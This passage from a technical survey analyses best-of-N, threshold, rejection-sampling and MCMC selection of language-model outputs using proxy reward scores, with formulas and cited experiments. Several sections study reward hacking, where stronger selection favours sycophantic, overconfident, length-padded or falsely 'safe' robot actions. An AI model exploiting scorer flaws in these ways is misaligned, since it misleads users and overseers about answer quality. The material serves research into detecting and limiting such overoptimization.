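The hacking threshold is the strictness beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward still rises. One can calculate it exactly in the example of a scorer that is wrong about the top 2%. The average true reward of best-of-N is N/(N+1) × 0.98^(N+1), which peaks at 0.74 when N = 7, so drawing an eighth answer lowers the expected true reward even though it raises the expected proxy reward.

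A theorem by Khalaf and colleagues states that, as a selection rule becomes stricter, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. The theorem assumes that the true reward is bounded and that raising the strictness always shifts probability toward higher scores. Best-of-N meets the second condition because moving from N₁ to a larger N₂ multiplies the density at quantile u by (N₂/N₁) · u^(N₂−N₁), which increases with u.

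This claim is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers whose proxy scores lie between the 0.905 and 0.990 quantiles or above the 0.999 quantile, and 0 for all others. The chance that best-of-N returns a good answer is then 0.990^N − 0.905^N + 1 − 0.999^N. This is 9% at N = 1, 70% at N = 20, 31% at N = 300 and 95% at N = 3,000, so the curve has two turning points. The proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with the strictness. The conclusion does hold for best-of-N if the true reward has at most one turning point as the proxy score rises. Many plausible scorers meet this condition, including one that is reliable up to some score and misleading above it.

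When the single-turning-point shape holds, there are four possible regimes:

| Regime | Average true reward as strictness rises | A scorer that could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout | Noisy but never misleading |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | Right about most answers, wrong about the highest-scoring |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | Wrong about most answers, right about the very best |
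| Immediate decline | Falls throughout | Ranks worse answers higher |

Despite the theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", reward hacking is only one of the four regimes. An imperfect scorer can also give steady improvement, as the example with normal errors shows. Where the theorem holds, it simplifies the search for the best N. If the true reward rises with N and then clearly drops, the operator has passed the best N and can stop searching. If the true reward drops from the start, a larger N may still be better, because under reward grokking the true reward later recovers.

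Khalaf and colleagues distinguish the regimes by how the true reward changes at the bottom and top of the score range. The change at the top determines what happens at very large N, but the change at the bottom is a poor guide to what happens at small N, because a single draw can already fall anywhere in the range. A direct calculation shows that the best of two answers beats a single draw on average exactly when true reward and score quantile are positively correlated. The ordinary correlation between scorer and quality therefore predicts the effect of the first step of selection. The highest-scoring answers determine the effect of the last steps, so a developer who checks only the correlation can miss reward hacking.

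Finding the threshold normally requires some true rewards. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, estimates it from answers that have both a proxy and a true reward. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes a warning sign that needs only the proxy scores, but it is designed for scorers that separate right from wrong answers. The paper leaves open the case in which wrong answers score higher on average, where a warning would be most valuable. The threshold can also differ between prompts, so the N that works best on average may be too strict for some prompts and too lax for others.

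### What selection favors in practice

Measured errors in reward models often follow recognisable features of the text, of which length is the most familiar. Gao and colleagues saw models optimised on reward scores write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that part of the link between length and score reflects real content, and that scores stop rising with length beyond about 100 tokens. A rule that removed every effect of length would therefore discard some useful information.

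Reward models also tend to score confident answers above hedged ones, whether or not the confidence is justified. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes the resulting incentive to replace cautious wording with confident wording. Under best-of-N, this can happen without any training of the reference model. If three of four answers are hedged, a scorer with this bias may still select the confident one, even when the evidence supports caution.

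Agreement with the user is a third such feature. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measures how often a user's wrong suggestion led each of five reward models to favor the wrong answer on questions it otherwise got right. The rate ranged from 25% to 87% on a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, and from 22% to 55% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Within one model family, the GSM8K rate fell from 60% at 0.6 billion parameters to 25% at 8 billion. Size alone does not remove the bias, because another 8-billion-parameter reward model had a rate of 76%.

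*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that best-of-N makes a feature more common exactly when answers with the feature have a higher average u^(N−1) than answers without it, where u is an answer's score quantile. At N = 2 this condition compares average quantiles, but at large N it depends almost entirely on the highest quantiles. A feature that doesn't change the average score can therefore still become more common at large N if it is common among the top-scoring answers. The paper reports that rewards favor agreement with the user in this way for a nontrivial fraction of benchmark prompts.

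Even a small scoring bonus for agreeing with the user can make agreement much more common among high-scoring answers. Suppose 30% of answers agree with the user, and agreement adds half a standard deviation to scores that are otherwise normally distributed. Among answers that score at least two standard deviations above the average disagreeing answer, 56% agree with the user. At three standard deviations, the share is 66%.

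Relying on an imperfect scorer does the most harm when the goal is honesty. Suppose a user suggests a wrong answer to a question, and 5% of the reference model's answers repeat it while the rest are correct. Suppose also that the scorer ranks the wrong answer first on a quarter of such questions, about the lowest rate in the GSM8K test, and last on the others. Best-of-16 then raises the share of answers that repeat the user's mistake from 5% to 14%, and best-of-64 raises it to 24%, because a larger batch is more likely to contain the wrong answer.

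These features are also hard to treat one at a time. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports findings by Beigi and colleagues (2026) that exploits based on length and on agreement look almost the same in a reward model's internal representations. A model optimised to exploit one bias also showed more of the other.

The average true reward can be a misleading measure of safety. In the earlier example with rare huge errors, the average rises from 1.74 to 2.20 between N = 16 and N = 64, while the chance of returning an answer with an inflated score grows from 1.6% to 6.2%. If those answers were dangerous instead of average, a sensible operator would stop increasing N well before the hacking threshold.

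*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines this problem in models that control robots. A verifier predicts how safe and how successful each candidate action will be, and the system executes the one with the highest combined score. As the number of candidates, N, grew, the system increasingly chose actions whose predictions were too optimistic. The researchers counted safe task completions separately from episodes with any violation of a safety constraint. When they softened the selection at N = 75, no single setting was best on both measures for every type of verifier error.

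Experiments with a gold scorer may understate this loss of quality. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments measure only the gap between the proxy and the labels, and that labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to meet their intent. If the gold scorer also gives higher scores to confident or agreeable answers, the measured "true" reward can keep rising while honesty declines.

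## Accepting the first answer above a fixed score

A threshold rule draws answers one at a time and returns the first whose proxy reward is at least λ. (Here λ is a score, not the selection strength of soft best-of-N.) If a share s of the reference model's answers score that high, the system needs 1/s draws on average. Whether the rule accepts an answer doesn't depend on the other answers drawn. If λ lies at a known quantile of the scores, the rule is equivalent to picking at random from a top fraction of the reference model's answers.

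### The accuracy ceiling for retries

The simplest scorer is a checker that passes or fails each answer, such as a suite of software tests. Let p be the probability that a single draw from the reference model is correct. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A draw is then correct and accepted with probability p·TPR, and wrong and accepted with probability (1−p)·FPR. The accuracy among accepted answers is:

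accuracy = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR)

This formula does not include the number of draws. Draws are independent, so for a given prompt, an answer accepted on the fiftieth attempt is as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first. Retrying makes the system more likely to return an answer, but only a better model or a better checker can make that answer more likely to be correct.

| Model's success rate p | Checker | Accuracy of accepted answers | Average draws |
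|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Lenient (TPR 0.95, FPR 0.10) | 70% | 3.7 |
| 0.20 | Strict (TPR 0.60, FPR 0.02) | 88% | 7.4 |
| 0.02 | Lenient | 16% | 8.5 |
| 0.02 | Strict | 38% | 31.6 |

The strict checker is more accurate even though it rejects 40% of correct answers, because acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the ratio of TPR to FPR. This ratio is 9.5 for the lenient checker and 30 for the strict one. A model that succeeds 2% of the time starts with odds of 1 to 49, so reaching 90% accuracy (odds of 9 to 1) requires a ratio of 441. To reach that ratio, even a checker that accepts every correct answer could accept at most one in 441 wrong answers.

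In practice, the system stops after some maximum number of draws, N. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact probability that it has returned a correct answer by then:

accuracy × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor is the chance that at least one of N answers passes. With p = 0.2, the lenient checker does better when N is small. At N = 4, it returns a correct answer 50% of the time, against 39% for the strict one. The strict checker overtakes it at N = 10, and at N = 16 it returns a correct answer 80% of the time, against 70% for the lenient one. The best strictness therefore depends on how many answers the operator can draw.

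A numerical score also becomes a checker at each value of λ, with its own TPR and FPR. As λ varies, these pairs trace the ROC curve. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that this curve and coverage together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the optimal policy. Raising λ lowers both rates, and accuracy improves only if the FPR falls by the larger factor. That may not happen at high λ, as in the earlier example of wrong answers with widely varying scores.

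Raising λ in a threshold rule can therefore cause overoptimization. Drawing more answers at a fixed λ does not, whereas raising N in best-of-N can. Iyengar observes that with many draws, best-of-N has the accuracy of only the highest-scoring answers, while a threshold rule has the average accuracy of all answers scoring above λ. Which accuracy is higher depends on the scorer.

### Experiments with imperfect checkers

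*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. Each task comes with a few unit tests, and extended versions of both collections add many hidden ones. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the checker and the extended tests as the true reward. They generated at least 200 programs per task and model for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP, then calculated the accuracy each model would reach with unlimited retries.

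Weaker models had lower ceilings, and several could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however often they retried. The formula predicts part of this result, since a lower p reduces accuracy even if the checker treats every model's programs alike. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. In one task, for example, a program had to return only the positive numbers from a list. One solution wrongly converted decimals to integers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

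The team then penalized errors. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost a fixed number of points, and finding no passing program within K attempts earned nothing. Although computation carried no penalty, the best K was 5 or less for all four models in this test when an error lost 4 points. With a large enough penalty for errors, the best K was zero, meaning the best policy was not to attempt the tasks.

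A small but positive best K is surprising because the formula never produces one for a single prompt. If an error loses c points, accepted answers gain points on average only when their accuracy exceeds c/(1+c), which is 80% for c = 4. Retries don't change that accuracy, so one should either keep drawing until an answer passes or not draw at all. Stroebl and colleagues attribute the finite optimum to the mix of easy and hard tasks. Easy tasks soon produce a passing program, so later attempts go to the hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

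Suppose half the prompts have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0.02, and the checker is the lenient one. Answers accepted on the first draw are correct 54% of the time, but those accepted on the tenth are correct only 32% of the time, because most prompts still unanswered by then are hard. If the system retries until every prompt has an answer, overall accuracy is 43%. An operator who can't tell easy prompts from hard ones can therefore treat a late acceptance as a reason to doubt the answer.

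These experiments used short tasks and models from 2024 or earlier, so their numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Among the programs that passed, the share that were wrong rose steeply with K for Llama 3.1 70B and much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models. The team could not explain this difference.

Iyengar later tested 26 models with six kinds of checker on seven benchmarks in mathematics, science questions and software, and found that wrong answers from stronger models pass the checker more often. This is compatible with the finding above, because Stroebl and colleagues' ceilings depend on the share of accepted answers that are wrong, while Iyengar measures the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. A stronger model can have a higher FPR and still be more accurate, because it makes far fewer mistakes. With a TPR of 1, a model with p = 0.8 and an FPR of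 0.2 has an accuracy of 95%, while one with p = 0.2 and an FPR of only 0.1 has 71%.

Having several judges vote doesn't raise the ceiling when the judges make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers to the MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Given enough draws, voting lowers the accuracy of accepted answers whenever it increases the FPR by a larger factor than the TPR. For example, if p = 0.2 and voting raises the TPR from 0.8 to 0.9 and the FPR from 0.3 to 0.4, accuracy drops from 40% to 36%. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

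Iyengar's method, SPLIT, estimates p, TPR and FPR from a small labelled pilot, typically 8 to 64 answers per task. It then chooses the models, number of draws and strictness for a given budget. On new tasks, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

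### Why one score cannot serve every prompt

A fixed λ makes sense only if a given score means the same thing for every prompt, and training a reward model on comparisons does not ensure this. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* reports large differences in the median score across 100 prompts, even with the same language model and reward model.

Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 1 on every prompt but average 0 on one prompt and 3 on another. With λ = 2, the first prompt takes 44 draws on average. The second takes 1.2 and gets almost no selection, because 84% of its answers pass. A third prompt with an average score of −2 would take more than 30,000 draws. These differences might reflect the quality of the answers, but they might equally be an accident of training.

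With the prompt's 99th-percentile score, κ, as a benchmark, the paper converts a score v into an estimated probability that a user would accept the answer:

acceptance rate = min{2e^v / (e^v + e^κ), 1}

The fraction e^v / (e^v + e^κ) is the Bradley-Terry probability that a labeller prefers the answer over one that scores at the benchmark. Doubling this fraction gives a rate of 1 for an answer at the benchmark, 0.76 for one half a point below, and 0.24 for one two points below. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores shifts κ by the same amount, so every rate stays the same.

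A percentile benchmark cannot detect that all the answers to a prompt are bad, because every prompt has a top 1%. A fixed threshold can, if a given score means the same thing on every prompt. Rho and Lee's scorer, whose zero point marks an acceptable answer, therefore suits a fixed threshold, as does a verifier trained to predict correctness. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* makes a similar distinction. It converts ordinary reward scores to quantiles, but notes that for scores that measure correctness, this conversion optimises relative performance on each prompt instead of average accuracy.

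### Deciding when to stop

A per-prompt threshold should depend on the penalty for another draw. Suppose the best answer so far is at quantile u of the scores and each draw carries a penalty c on the same scale. The next answer beats it with probability 1 − u and, when it does, improves on it by (1 − u)/2 on average. The expected gain is therefore (1 − u)²/2. Another draw is worthwhile only while this exceeds c, so the system should stop once u reaches 1 − √(2c).

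This is a case of the Pandora's box problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. Someone pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and may keep the best prize found. With identical boxes, the optimal rule is to stop at the first prize above a fixed threshold. The threshold is set so that the expected excess of a new prize over it equals the cost of opening a box.

The same reasoning shows how much a threshold saves over best-of-N. If the threshold is at quantile q, accepted answers are evenly spread between q and 1, so their mean quantile is (1 + q)/2. The average number of draws is n = 1/(1 − q), which makes the mean quantile 1 − 1/(2n). For best-of-N it is N/(N+1), or 1 − 1/(N+1). The two are equal when:

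n = (N + 1)/2

Accepting the first answer above the 87.5th percentile gives a mean quantile of 0.9375, the same as best-of-15, but takes 8 draws on average instead of 15. Compared with best-of-N, the saving approaches half the draws as N grows.

The number of draws varies widely around the average. In 13% of cases, none of the first 15 answers scores above the threshold, so the threshold rule keeps drawing, whereas best-of-15 would return the highest-scoring of those answers. A threshold rule that draws answers one at a time can also take longer, because it must wait for each score before deciding whether to continue, while best-of-15 can generate all its answers in parallel.

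The calculation also assumes that the system knows each answer's quantile. In practice it must estimate the score distribution while drawing. The optimal-stopping paper does this as follows:

1. Draw a minimum number of answers and exponentiate their scores.
2. Fit an exponential curve to the values above the median, and calculate upper and lower confidence limits for its scale.
3. Use the lower limit to estimate the benchmark κ, and the upper limit to estimate how much another draw might gain.
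4. Stop if the best answer's acceptance rate is above the resulting threshold. Otherwise draw another answer and repeat.

The upper limit gives the rule an optimistic estimate of future draws, so an unlucky start is less likely to make it stop too early. For exponentially distributed rewards, the paper proves that the expected loss from not knowing the distribution is at most about the average reward, up to logarithmic factors, when the confidence limits hold. This bound is loose, so the main evidence for the method is experimental.

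Those experiments used 200 prompts, four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two reward models, and 960 stored answers for each combination. For target acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, the adaptive rule needed 15% to 35% fewer answers than best-of-N to reach the same rate, with the largest savings at the strictest targets. For most cost settings, when both methods drew the same number of answers on average, the adaptive rule's answer scored higher in more than 54% of comparisons. All of these results use the proxy reward, so they show that the rule needs fewer answers to reach a given score but give no evidence about the true reward.

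The two-stage method of *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* gives up part of this saving for speed. After a first batch whose best answer is at quantile u, the expected gain from N₂ more draws is:

N₂/(N₂+1) − u + u^(N₂+1)/(N₂+1)

Ten more draws add 0.038 on average if u is 0.90, but only 0.004 if u is 0.97. In simulations with 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set, the two-stage method matched best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer answers when waiting time was not penalized. With the true quantiles it would have needed 25% fewer, so estimation error removed more than half of its possible saving. An ideal rule that draws one answer at a time would need 48.75% fewer.

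When waiting time is counted, the savings depend heavily on how the server's batch time changes with batch size. When batch time did not depend on size, the saving almost vanished. When it grew in proportion to size and a second of waiting counted as much as 100 answers, the method reduced the weighted total of answers and waiting time by 28.2%, compared with 9.9% for a version that ignored how long the first batch had taken. The researchers simulated these delays and have not tested the method on a live server. They also disclose that AI tools wrote most of the simulation code and that they did not review all of it line by line.

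### Sharing a budget across prompts

An operator who has several prompts at once can move draws from easy prompts to hard ones. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) illustrates this with a budget of 50 draws and two prompts, one on which a draw succeeds with probability 0.95 and one on which it succeeds with probability 0.05. Giving each prompt 25 draws solves 1.72 of them on average. Giving each 10 draws and spending the other 30 on whichever remains unsolved raises the average to 1.87.

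AdaBoN uses part of the sampling budget to draw the same number of answers for every prompt, and estimates each prompt's score distribution from them. It then allocates the remaining draws one by one, each time to the prompt with the largest expected gain in its best score. This greedy procedure would be optimal if the estimates were exact, because each additional draw on a prompt has an expected gain no larger than the one before. AdaBoN generates answers in only two rounds, so waiting times stay short.

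The main experiment used batches of five prompts with an average budget of 120 draws per prompt, including 90 for the initial samples. Raman and colleagues compared the sum of the best scores under AdaBoN with the sum under an equal allocation. Across 12 pairs of language model and reward model, AdaBoN's median win rate was between 0.54 and 0.62, where 0.5 would mean no advantage. AdaBoN also remained competitive with equal allocations that had budgets about 20% larger, and its advantage grew with the number of prompts in a batch.

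These gains are again measured in proxy reward, and the allocation could make scoring errors worse. AdaBoN gives extra draws to prompts whose scores seem likely to rise further. This may be because the model occasionally answers them very well, or because the scorer occasionally gives an answer far too high a score.

### When nothing passes

A threshold rule needs a limit on the number of draws and a plan for when no answer passes within that limit. The system can return the highest-scoring answer it drew, use a fallback such as a stronger model or a human, or abstain. Returning the highest-scoring answer makes the rule the same as best-of-N on the prompts where nothing passed, which are disproportionately the hard ones.

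With p = 0.2, the strict checker rejects all eight draws 31% of the time. A rejected answer has only a 9% chance of being correct, since the checker rejects 40% of correct answers and 98% of wrong ones. Returning a rejected answer instead of abstaining would therefore add about 3 correct and 28 wrong answers per 100 prompts. Using a numerical score to choose among the rejected answers could do better, but for medical or legal questions the operator would need evidence that it does. For a request to draft a birthday message, returning the best attempt is probably harmless.

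Giving up early on hard prompts can reduce computation by a larger proportion than it reduces the number of draws. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) found that prompts with lower success rates produced longer answers. In every workload it tested, incorrect answers were also longer than correct ones.

When no answer passes, the checker may be at fault. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests checkers that language models write for agents' tasks. In its archived results, checkers that rejected every test case, good or bad, caused 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections. This suggests that some checkers do reject every correct solution to a task, which Stroebl and colleagues doubted would happen in practice. They considered false rejections a lesser problem because one can keep sampling until a correct answer passes. More sampling cannot help when the checker rejects everything, but running it on an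 answer known to be correct would expose the fault.

### Calibrating a threshold on labelled answers

An operator with labelled answers can choose λ to meet a target error rate. *Give Up to Get More* sets reward-model thresholds so that a chosen share α of the incorrect answers in a calibration set passes, then measures how many correct and incorrect answers to other problems pass.

Conformal methods add an exact guarantee to this procedure. Suppose the operator has scores for 499 incorrect answers and sets λ at the tenth highest. If a new incorrect answer comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any of the 500 ranks in the combined list. It passes only if it ranks in the top ten, which happens with probability 10/500, or 2%. With n incorrect answers, setting λ at the k-th highest score gives an FPR of k/(n+1). This holds whatever the shape of the score distribution,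 provided that no scores tie and that the old and new answers are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and new answers, so the FPR on a particular prompt can be much higher. The guarantee also covers only a single draw. If the model cannot solve a prompt, each draw has a 2% chance of passing, and a system that allows 32 draws returns a wrong answer 48% of the time.

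Calibrating the whole procedure, including the limit on draws, is safer. Conformal risk control, an extension of the conformal method, bounds the average of a chosen loss per prompt, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention. With n labelled prompts, the operator picks the lowest λ at which (errors + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the target. For 199 prompts and a target of 5%, that allows up to nine errors.

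This method requires that raising λ never turns a success into an error. That holds for a system that draws one answer and either returns it or abstains, but not for one that retries. If a correct answer scores 0.6 and the next answer is wrong but scores 0.9, the retrying system returns the correct answer at λ = 0.5 and the wrong one at λ = 0.7.

Testing a few thresholds directly avoids the problem. If the system returns no wrong answers on 59 independent prompts at a threshold fixed in advance, the operator can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 5%, because a rate of 5% or more would produce this result less than 5% of the time. If the operator chooses among five thresholds using the same data, a bad threshold is more likely to pass by chance, so the requirement rises to 90 prompts without a wrong answer. A system that always abstains would also pass this test. To control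 errors among the answers that users see, the operator should count only prompts that received an answer.

The independent unit here is the prompt. Fifty answers to each of ten prompts may be little help in predicting how the scorer will do on an eleventh, since it can have the same weakness on all fifty answers to a prompt. Pooling answers across prompts can also make a scorer look better than it is. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, Iyengar measured the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one. It was 0.79 when he pooled the tasks but 0.75 within a task, partly because easier tasks had higher scores.

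A change of prompts breaks these guarantees in more than one way. If the new prompts are harder but the scorer scores correct and wrong answers as before, the FPR guarantee still holds but accuracy falls. The strict checker's drops from 88% to 38% when p falls from 0.2 to 0.02. If the new prompts have a different score offset, the FPR itself changes. For normally distributed scores with λ set to pass 2% of wrong answers, an upward shift of one standard deviation lets 15% through. Replacing the reference model can have a similar effect. For checkers that give scores, Iyengar attributes the higher FPR on stronger models' answers to how the threshold is calibrated, which is a reason to recalibrate after every change of model.

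The share of draws that pass gives a partial warning without new labels. If TPR and FPR have not changed, the average success rate of the new prompts is:

p = (share that pass − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the strict checker, a fall in this share from 13.6% to 3.2% implies that p has fallen from 0.20 to 0.02. The estimate will be wrong if the new prompts have also changed the TPR or FPR, and the operator needs fresh labels to check whether they have.

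## Accepting answers at random, weighted by their score

A threshold rule accepts every answer that scores above λ, whereas a random criterion can accept any answer but is more likely to accept those with higher scores. The acceptance probabilities usually come from a trade-off between a high score and closeness to the reference model.

### The target distribution

Suppose we want the distribution π that maximizes the average proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

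E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The coefficient β is the price of one unit of KL. A small β makes KL cheap and selection strict. To find the solution, define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives:

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. The unique solution is therefore π*, the reference distribution with each answer reweighted by e^(r/β). If one answer scores β points higher than another, the reweighting multiplies its odds against the other by e, or about 2.7. Here 1/β is the λ used earlier for soft best-of-N.

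### Drawing from it exactly

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Classical rejection sampling doesn't need it. Under π*, an answer has a density ratio of e^(r/β)/Z, which is at most e^(R_max/β)/Z if no score exceeds R_max. The sampler draws an answer from the reference model and accepts it with a probability equal to its ratio divided by this maximum. Z cancels, which leaves:

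probability of acceptance = e^((r − R_max)/β)

If the sampler rejects the answer, it draws another. The chance of drawing y and accepting it is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r/β), so accepted answers follow π* exactly. The rule gives the following results for the four equally likely answers in the first example, with β = 0.2 and R_max = 1.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
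| Probability of acceptance | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Share of returned answers | 2% | 6% | 17% | 75% |

The sampler needs 4.9 draws on average. The average true reward is 0.47, which is better than the 0.40 from always returning D but worse than the 0.50 from no selection.

### Why the number of draws can explode

The average number of draws is e^(R_max/β)/Z. Suppose we lower β to 0.01 in the example. If R_max is 0.9, the score of D, the sampler accepts D whenever it appears and needs about 4 draws. If R_max is 1, it accepts D with a probability of only e^(−10) and needs about 88,000 draws. Any gap g between R_max and the best score the model can reach multiplies the number of draws by e^(g/β), which grows exponentially with 1/β. If R_max is too low, answers that score above it get less weight than π* assigns them, because the sampler can't accept an answer with a probability above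 1.

Even with a precise R_max, the sampler can need many draws when very high scores are rare. Suppose scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and R_max is six standard deviations above the mean. The sampler then needs about 245 draws at β = 1, 22,000 at β = 0.5 and 9 million at β = 0.25. At β = 0.25, its answers average about four standard deviations above the mean, which best-of-N achieves with roughly 20,000 draws. When scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the sampler needs only about 1/β draws.

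*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a worst-case bound for models that build an output in T steps, with rejection sampling at every step. If rewards lie between −B and B, the average number of proposals is at most T · e^(2B/β), so halving β squares the exponential factor in the bound. The paper's method needs fewer proposals because it replaces the fixed maximum with a learned one that depends on the output so far. A small share δ of proposals may exceed the learned maximum, which makes the sampling approximate. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the method achieved similar alignment with 7 times fewer queries than best-of-N and 12.5 times fewer than exact rejection sampling. With a diffusion language model and a fixed prompt, it used 20% to 40% fewer queries than best-of-N.

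### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N draws N answers from the reference model and picks one with probability proportional to e^(r/β). It doesn't need R_max because it compares the candidates with each other. With N = 1 it returns an answer from the reference model, and as N grows with β fixed, its output distribution converges to π*.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the remaining error. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL from π* to the output of soft best-of-N is at most:

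sinh²(1/(2β)) / N

For small β this is roughly e^(1/β)/(4N), so the number of answers needed again grows exponentially in 1/β. In the worst case, guaranteeing a KL of 0.1 takes 366 answers at β = 0.2 and about 55,000 at β = 0.1. A sharper bound in the same paper uses the actual spread of the weights e^(r/β). For evenly spread scores, it requires only about 15 answers at β = 0.2 and 38 at β = 0.1.

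The paper also claims that the 1/N rate cannot be improved in general, but a direct calculation suggests that the true error shrinks faster. For two equally likely answers, one with three times the weight of the other, the KL is 0.035 at N = 2, 0.008 at N = 4 and 0.0017 at N = 8, falling by a factor of more than four each time N doubles. The upper bound still holds, but it is loose for large batches.

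The paper also bounds how far the average proxy reward of soft best-of-N falls below the target's. If exact rejection sampling with R_max = 1 would need D draws on average, the shortfall is at most a fraction (D − 1)/(D − 1 + N) of the target's average proxy reward. A batch of N = 9D draws therefore keeps the shortfall below 10%. With a smaller batch, soft best-of-N still returns an answer after N draws, while exact sampling might need more, but the answer comes from a distribution closer to the reference model's.

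### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, whose only setting is μ, the mean of a Poisson distribution. The method draws a random number n′ from this distribution, generates n′ + 1 answers (μ + 1 on average) and returns the one with the highest score.

The randomness enters through the batch size, but the effect on the output resembles score weighting. The returned answer lies below quantile u only if the first answer does, which has probability u, and all n′ others do too, which has probability e^(−μ(1−u)) on average. Differentiating the product gives the density of the selected quantile:

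(1 + μu) · e^(−μ(1−u))

The best-of-Poisson density is close to an exponential function of u, which is the form of π* when scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1. Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-Poisson with π* at equal average scores and find that its KL exceeds the optimum by at most 0.007. The same comparison gives an excess of about 0.02 for best-of-2. Since best-of-N is already so close to optimal, the practical gain is small. With 16 draws on average, best-of-Poisson has a mean quantile of 0.938 and a KL of 1.78, against 0.941 and 1.84 for best-of-16. Its more useful property is that μ can take any positive value, so an operator can choose a strictness between best-of-1 and best-of-2.

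Best-of-Poisson approximates a distribution that weights answers by their quantiles. It matches a target based on raw scores only if those scores are evenly spread.

### QAlign

The methods so far draw complete answers independently, so they depend on the reference model producing a high-scoring answer from scratch. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, instead revise one answer repeatedly. Their method, QAlign, uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that produce a sequence of related samples whose long-run frequencies match a chosen distribution. Each step works as follows:

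1. Choose a random position in the current answer.
2. Keep the text before that position and let the reference model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new answer with probability min{1, e^((r_new − r_old)/β) × (old length / new length)}. Otherwise keep the old one.

A revision of equal length that raises the score is always accepted. With β = 0.5, one that lowers the score by a point is accepted 13.5% of the time, which lets the chain leave an answer that is only locally good. The length ratio corrects for the choice of position, because any given position is less likely to be chosen in a longer answer. The rule doesn't use Z or R_max. It doesn't need token probabilities either, so an API is enough if callers can supply the beginning of an answer for the model to continue.

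The chain converges to π* from any starting point, but no fixed number of steps guarantees that it is close. Successive answers share their openings, so 1,000 steps provide less information than 1,000 independent draws. The steps of one chain must also run in order, whereas a best-of-N system can generate its candidates in parallel. However, each step regenerates only part of an answer, about half on average if answer lengths stay similar.

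For questions with definite answers, QAlign returns the most common final answer in the chain, and for open-ended tasks it returns the text most similar to the others. Comparing it with best-of-N therefore tests voting as well as sampling. Faria and Smith used an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had not been through preference training, a general reward model of the same size and 1,024 samples per question. The last column of the table shows voting with a preference-trained version of the model.

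| Accuracy (%) | Best-of-N | Majority vote, no scorer | Vote weighted by e^(r/β) | QAlign | Majority vote, preference-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

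Most of QAlign's lead over best-of-N could come from voting, since a majority vote without a scorer beats best-of-N by 8.8 points. The comparison also tests best-of-N at only one setting, which is very strict and past the point where its accuracy had begun to fall. The weighted vote is a fairer test of the chain, because it converges to the same decision as QAlign but uses independent draws. QAlign beats it on all five benchmarks, though by only 0.3 points on MMLU-Redux. The preference-trained model with voting is slightly ahead of QAlign on three benchmarks, and QAlign's higher average comes from MATH500 and TruthfulQA.

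### Bounds for soft best-of-N

Aminian and colleagues analyze what softening does to KL and to regret, the shortfall in true reward against the best possible answer. For scores between 0 and R_max, their bound on the KL from the reference model is:

KL ≤ log( N / (1 + (N − 1) · e^(−R_max/β)) )

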